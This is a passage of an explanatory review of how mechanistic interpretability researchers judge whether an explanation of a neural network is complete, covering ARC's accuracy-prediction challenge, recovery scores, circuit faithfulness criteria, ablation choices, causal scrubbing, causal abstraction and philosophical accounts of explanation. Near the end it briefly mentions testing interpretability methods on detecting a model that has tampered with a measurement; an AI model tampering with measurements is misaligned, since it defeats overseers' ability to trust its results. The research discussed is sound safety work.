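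Language models may meet ARC's challenge before human researchers do. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra small networks to build, repair and analyze, with at most 50 runs of a network per attempt. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 256 of 271 in which the answer also depended on stated statistical assumptions. AlgZoo's challenge resembles the second kind, since the distribution of its inputs is known. But the benchmark does not include AlgZoo or require answers to match the accuracy of sampling with the same compute, and nearly all the failures involved trained weights. No public result appears to meet ARC's challenge yet.

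### Is predicting accuracy too much to ask?

Understanding how something works is different from predicting a number about it. Someone who learns that neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number knows something true about the network, even without knowing how often the network is right. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) makes the related point that, in science generally, accurate predictions alone do not make a model explanatory. It uses the philosopher Craver's distinction between models that describe a phenomenon and models that identify the parts, activities and organization that produce it.

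ARC partly avoids this problem by requiring the estimate to be mechanistic. It therefore does not count sampling as an explanation, even though sampling predicts accuracy very well. But the standard then depends heavily on the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not defined.

The standard also doesn't require that a person understand anything. ARC expects that an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and that an algorithm will use it to make estimates. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what such an explanation would look like for a chess program. ARC answered that it should predict how often the program wins, and that the prediction should be lower for games where the program isn't trying to win. It would not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a person, ARC said. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues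 that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them. On that view, ARC's kind could be excellent for estimating how often a system will fail but useless for learning how it works. ARC seems to accept this, since it says its approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability".

Comparing an estimate with sampling measures efficiency as well as insight. These networks are so small that a laptop can try a million sequences in seconds. A correct explanation that took an hour to turn into an estimate would fail the test, although a researcher might learn more from it than from the sample.

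These are good reasons not to treat the standard as a definition of understanding, but it is more reasonable as a test of whether an explanation is *complete*. Someone relying on the formulas for five neurons and the handmade network with 99% accuracy would expect about 1 error in 100 sequences instead of nearly 5, even though together they look like most of an explanation. The other errors are still unexplained, and Keane's experiment suggests looking at how the eight smaller numbers affect the 11 neurons for which ARC has no formula.

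## Standards proposed for how much must be explained

ARC's standard requires researchers to predict a network's accuracy from its weights. Most researchers use less demanding tests, in which they change or replace part of a network and compare its behavior before and after. Each of these tests rules out some bad explanations but not others.

### Recovered performance

The simplest standard is the share of performance that remains when a description replaces the network:

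recovery = (description's score − baseline) / (network's score − baseline)

The baseline is usually either guessing or the network with all the relevant parts removed. Suppose a network gets 99% of inputs right, its description gets 95% right, and guessing would get 1% right. Recovery is then (95 − 1)/(99 − 1), or about 96%.

That sounds nearly complete, but the network makes 100 errors and the description makes 500, five times as many. How often the two disagree depends on whether they make the same errors:

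| | The description repeats every network error | The two share no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network is wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Only the description is wrong | 400 | 500 |
| Both are wrong | 100 | 0 |
| Inputs with different answers | 4% | 6% |

Recovery is 96% in both columns. In the first, someone who used the description's errors to predict the network's would find every error the network makes, along with 400 false alarms. In the second, they would get 500 false alarms and find none of the network's errors.

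Recovery is still in wide use. Many of Kantamneni and Tegmark's percentages for GPT-J are of this kind.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria that many researchers still apply to circuits. They studied GPT-2 small on a task in which the right answer is the name that appears only once, the same task on which Zhang and colleagues later compared errors. The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, some steer attention away from that name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

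The researchers measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other, which averages 3.56 in the full model. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of all other heads with averages over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They left the MLPs alone, although the model cannot do the task without them. The criteria are:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit performs about as well as the model. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
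- *Completeness*: the circuit contains everything the model uses. If researchers remove the same heads from both, the two should still perform alike, whichever heads they choose.
- *Minimality*: the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For every head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter.

Completeness requires a circuit to include the model's backup components. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, each sufficient alone, a circuit with only one is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works through the other route. In GPT-2, performance fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, because other heads took over the copying.

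The circuit included eight of these backup heads, and it looked complete when the researchers removed heads at random or by group. But when they searched for heads to remove one at a time, choosing each to increase the difference between the circuit and the model, they found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was easier to prove incomplete, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone would have ranked it above the better explanation.

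Faithfulness in this sense also measures only average performance, so the circuit in Zhang and colleagues' tests could score well and still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors.

Minimality can be a weak standard. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit met it, but some changed performance by only about 1%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly changed how well the circuit approximated the model.

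*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the three criteria as the usual way to evaluate a circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies them to how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, and one of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The paper calls the larger circuit complete within the layers it covers.

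However, under Wang and colleagues' definition, a circuit is less faithful the further its score is from the model's, whether above or below. When the labels in the prompt were symbols, the larger circuit scored above the model by more than the smaller one scored below it. The larger circuit was therefore less faithful, despite having 110 more heads.

### How the score depends on the test

The 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit is partly a result of how they measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

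- how finely to divide the model, for instance into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only some of its connections
- what to put in its place, such as zeros, an average or the activity from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token or only at certain ones
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

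They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

In a later test of the circuit, its score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activity with activity from another prompt instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination that best fits the original hypothesis, which specifies both connections and token positions, had a median score well over 100%.

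Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 300% |
| Average | 2.1 | 2.0 | 95% |

Dividing the averages gives 95%, as in the last row, while averaging the two percentages gives 193%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and that scores varied widely between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most prompts.

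Different tests can measure different things, so there may not be one correct test. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers that researchers compile from a program instead of training, so that the right circuit should be known in advance. One of these transformers outputs the share of characters so far that are an x. One connection in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activity with its activity on another input therefore changes nothing, and a test that does this excludes the connection from the circuit. A test that sets the activity to zero includes the connection, because the program needs the information that this removes.

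Three automatic search methods based on copying failed to recover the full circuit defined by zeros, but perfectly recovered the one defined by copying. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation. For GPT-2, they suggest using zeros if the circuit should cover the decision that a name comes next, and averages if it should cover only the choice between names.

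The choice of prompts has a similar effect. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports scores for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each with 5% of the model's connections. A score of 1 would mean the circuit matched the model. A circuit found on the basic sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on a variant with filler text scored 0.33 on the basic sentences.

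*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers still often leave such choices implicit. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out precautions for the simplest case, removing a single attention head. It recommends that researchers verify that their code removes what they intend, use a continuous score that still has room to fall, and compare the head with similar ones on data they did not use to select it. These checks take little effort and make an accidental result much less likely, but they can't determine which question an ablation should be used to answer.

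### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can also use the explanation itself to determine what to replace, as the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposed in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If an explanation is right about what a part of the network represents, that part's activity should be interchangeable between any two inputs for which the represented value is the same. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation can take their activity from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, choosing at random among the permitted inputs, and measures how well the network still performs.

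Suppose that a network reads three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could make these exchanges:

| Part | Value according to the explanation | Activity could come from |
|---|---|---|
| A | First number is above 3: yes | (8, 0, 4) |
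| B | Second number is above 3: yes | (1, 9, 2) |
| C | Irrelevant | (0, 2, 1) |

The network should still output "yes". If A responded to the exact size of the first number, or if C affected the output, performance would fall.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The explanation made three claims about what certain attention heads compute. Testing the first claim together with one of the others recovered 88% or 84% of performance, depending on which was added, and testing all three recovered 72%. On this scale, 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the intact model's loss of 0.0003. If balanced and unbalanced sequences were equally common, the loss at 0% would be at least 0.69, so a score of 72% would mean a loss of at least 0.19, more than 600 times the intact model's.

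The second test was on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by predicting B after "A B … A". The popular, simple account of how they work recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by expanding the account to include more pathways and to let the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one.

But weakening an explanation's claims can also raise its score. An explanation in which every detail of every part matters would permit no exchanges and score 100%. So the percentage means little without some measure of how much the explanation rules out.

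A formula with continuous values has the same problem. If an explanation says that a neuron's response to a number a is cos(2πa/97 + φ), almost every number has its own value, so hardly any responses can be exchanged. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the response into the formula's prediction and a residual, and exchanging only the residuals. If the residuals don't matter, performance should stay about the same.

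Some wrong explanations still pass. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example by Scheurer and colleagues in which a part can be explained as holding either a positive number x or 1/x. Inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so both explanations permit the same exchanges and get the same score. Redwood Research itself pointed out that an explanation can score too high if it leaves out parts that normally worsen the network's performance.

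Few researchers use the full causal scrubbing method today. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for complicated explanations, because the number of paths to check grows exponentially. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, said in a later comment that it "makes your explanations look bad", so researchers have little incentive to use it. He had also become unsure what scores like 50% meant. Redwood Research gave up interpretability within months, partly because of these results. Another researcher replied that an explanation of modular addition had held up well under causal scrubbing, so the method can give a good score when the explanation is good.

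Its main legacy is the practice of replacing activity with activity from another input, which is now a common alternative to zeros and averages.

### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

Causal scrubbing swaps only activations that, according to the proposed explanation, should not affect the network's answer. Researchers can learn more by making a swap that should change the answer and predicting the new one. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this approach, defines when a simple algorithm counts as an accurate summary of a more detailed system.

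Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results:

| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | triangle, triangle: match | triangle, square: no match | False |
| Input 2 | square, triangle: no match | square, square: match | False |
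| Input 1 with the first result from input 2 | no match | no match | True |

To test whether a network works this way, researchers choose the neurons that supposedly hold the first result. They run the network on input 1 and copy in those neurons' activity from input 2. Both original answers are False, so an answer of True is good evidence that the neurons carry the result of the comparison. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between prompts about months were tests of this kind.

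*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. Exact abstraction is all or nothing, which is rarely useful for trained networks, so Geiger and colleagues define an approximate version. The researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two results, how often to try each swap, and how to combine the differences into one score. If the score is above a cutoff, the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction.

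The theory does not set a cutoff, and how researchers combine the results can matter just as much. If 99 of 100 swaps succeed, the average is 99%, but the worst case is a complete failure. Most researchers report the average, but Beckers and colleagues proposed using the worst case, which is more like a compact proof.

### When thousands of explanations pass

A high score would be more convincing if only one explanation could get it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was the case on networks small enough to try nearly every possible explanation. The first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

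They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they deleted parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. The neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates consistent with their activity in 536 ways on average, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways to compute XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed with an interchange accuracy of 100%, in 159 different placements.

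As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first kind of search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for larger tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit that answered at random would get them all right one time in 16. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Some of the 85 circuits may also be spare routes to the same answer. Wang and colleagues' completeness test could rule those out, but it would not help to choose among the hundreds of readings of a single circuit. The problem also arises in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers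 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) conclude that matching an algorithm is necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be using it. They suggest asking instead whether two models share an explanation, whatever it is. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

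One proposed way to test whether two models do a task the same way is to make variants of each model, changing only parts that don't affect how it does the task. The test then checks whether a model's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If the two models work alike, this should be true about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always true, the score is 0.

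They first tried it on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were more than 96% accurate, so accuracy would not have distinguished them. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. A graded score like this could be useful in disputes such as the one over the clock and the pizza.

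On Wang and colleagues' task with names, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 when compared with Pythia models, while comparisons within each family scored 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But the researchers made the variants by changing parts outside circuits that others had published. If a published circuit leaves out something important, the variants may no longer work the same way, so the method still depends on deciding what a circuit must contain.

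### Which details belong in a mechanism

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about whether every added detail improves an explanation of the mechanism behind a phenomenon. If it does, the best explanation would be a complete copy of the system.

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that, other things being equal, an explanation improves with more relevant details, while irrelevant ones add nothing. They treat what needs explaining as a contrast, such as why one thing happened instead of another, and count a detail as relevant if it makes a difference to that contrast.

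How complete a description is depends on which contrast it is meant to explain. The weak second wave in Yip and colleagues' network makes almost no difference to why the network gives right answers instead of wrong ones, so a description that omits it is nearly complete for that question. The same description is badly incomplete as an explanation of why the scores follow the clock formula instead of the pizza formula, because the second wave is essential to explaining that.

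This account is sensible, but it does not give a figure for coverage. A tiny change to almost any weight will slightly alter some logit, so if the question is why the logits have exactly the values they do, nearly every weight is relevant and the complete explanation is the network itself. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers already have that explanation and that it doesn't help people understand anything. Far fewer details are relevant to a coarser question, but someone has to choose how coarse the question should be.

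Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should stop looking for the one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without calling any one level the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network, which depends on those people's goals.

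Descriptions of a network at different levels can both be right, but not if they predict different results for the same experiment. The clock and pizza formulas predict different margins for 30 + 4 modulo 59, so measuring that margin would count against at least one of them. Williams and colleagues recommend studying unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

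Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus more on the steps that researchers skip. For instance, showing that a part matters doesn't show what it does. They cite zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately stops a bird from singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its effect exaggerates what the region contributes. In contrast, GPT-2's backup heads lead researchers to underestimate how much the name movers normally do.

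Hu and colleagues want researchers to state precisely what they are explaining and then show separately that the network uses the information, what each part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks. A high score on one of these can't make up for missing evidence on another. For example, the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B clearly matter for addition, but this alone doesn't show that they multiply waves.

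*Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, starts with the two conflicting accounts of permutation networks and examines what makes one explanation better than another. It gathers qualities that philosophers have proposed, among them accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and unification, which is the ability to connect separate facts. It concludes that researchers in the field often neglect simplicity, unification and general laws.

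One of these qualities, being "hard to vary", comes close to a rule for how much detail to include. An explanation E has this quality if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where "accuracy" is the probability that E gives to the observed data. An extra detail is worth including only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. Suppose that a network is wrong on one input in 32, so that each unexplained error carries 5 bits of surprise. A new rule takes 30 bits to write down and predicts certain errors perfectly. If it covers ten errors, it saves about 50 bits and belongs in the explanation. If it covers four, it saves only 20 and should stay out.

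This is close to ARC's surprise accounting and has a similar weakness, because the result depends on how the researcher counts. With three times as much data, the rule that covered four errors might cover twelve, and it would then belong in the explanation even though the network had not changed. The framework is also more useful for ranking two explanations than for deciding when one is good enough.

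### Fixed, relative or no threshold

The best reason for a fixed threshold is that researchers can't move it after seeing their results. Georgopoulos and colleagues set one for their cosine fits, so anyone can check which cells passed.

But the same threshold allows more errors, relative to the full network's, when the network is more accurate. If guessing is 1% accurate, a circuit that recovers 96% of the network's accuracy above chance makes about five times as many errors as a network that is 99% accurate, and about 400 times as many as one that is 99.99% accurate. A fixed threshold would also need a fixed test, and Miller and colleagues' results suggest that no single ablation suits every question. A minimum standard is easier to defend. Any proposed circuit should at least beat a random one of the same size, as the circuit in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* clearly did.

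A threshold that depends on the explanation's purpose avoids these difficulties. Someone who wants a rough idea of the 99% network's accuracy may need only a description that gets 95%. Someone who wants to know when the network will fail needs a description that reproduces its errors, and someone who wants to change its behavior needs to know that interventions will work as predicted. This also fits Craver and Kaplan's account, in which what counts as complete depends on the question.

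A purpose-relative threshold lets researchers choose a purpose that their explanation already serves. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that illustrates this risk. Critics of distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used to find the answer directions in Llama, showed that its swaps can change a model's behavior through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Defenders replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the model. Both sides can be right, but the explanation would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know how the model normally works. A purpose-relative threshold is therefore convincing only if researchers state the purpose and the required score before they run the test.

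Others would not set a threshold. Miller and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation leaves something out. On this view, researchers should report what a description gets right, what it gets wrong and how they measured both, and let readers decide whether that is enough. Simon and colleagues similarly say that a theory of deep learning should be explicit about where it stops working. Shlegeris would stop measuring faithfulness, at least for large models. Researchers who use a model's internals would instead test whether their methods help with a practical task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with a measurement.

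Reporting everything is good practice under any standard, but it doesn't set an agreed point at which an explanation has failed. Practical tests do, though a method can pass one without anyone understanding why it works. That gap in understanding matters to someone who wants to know how a network adds, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to catch tampering.
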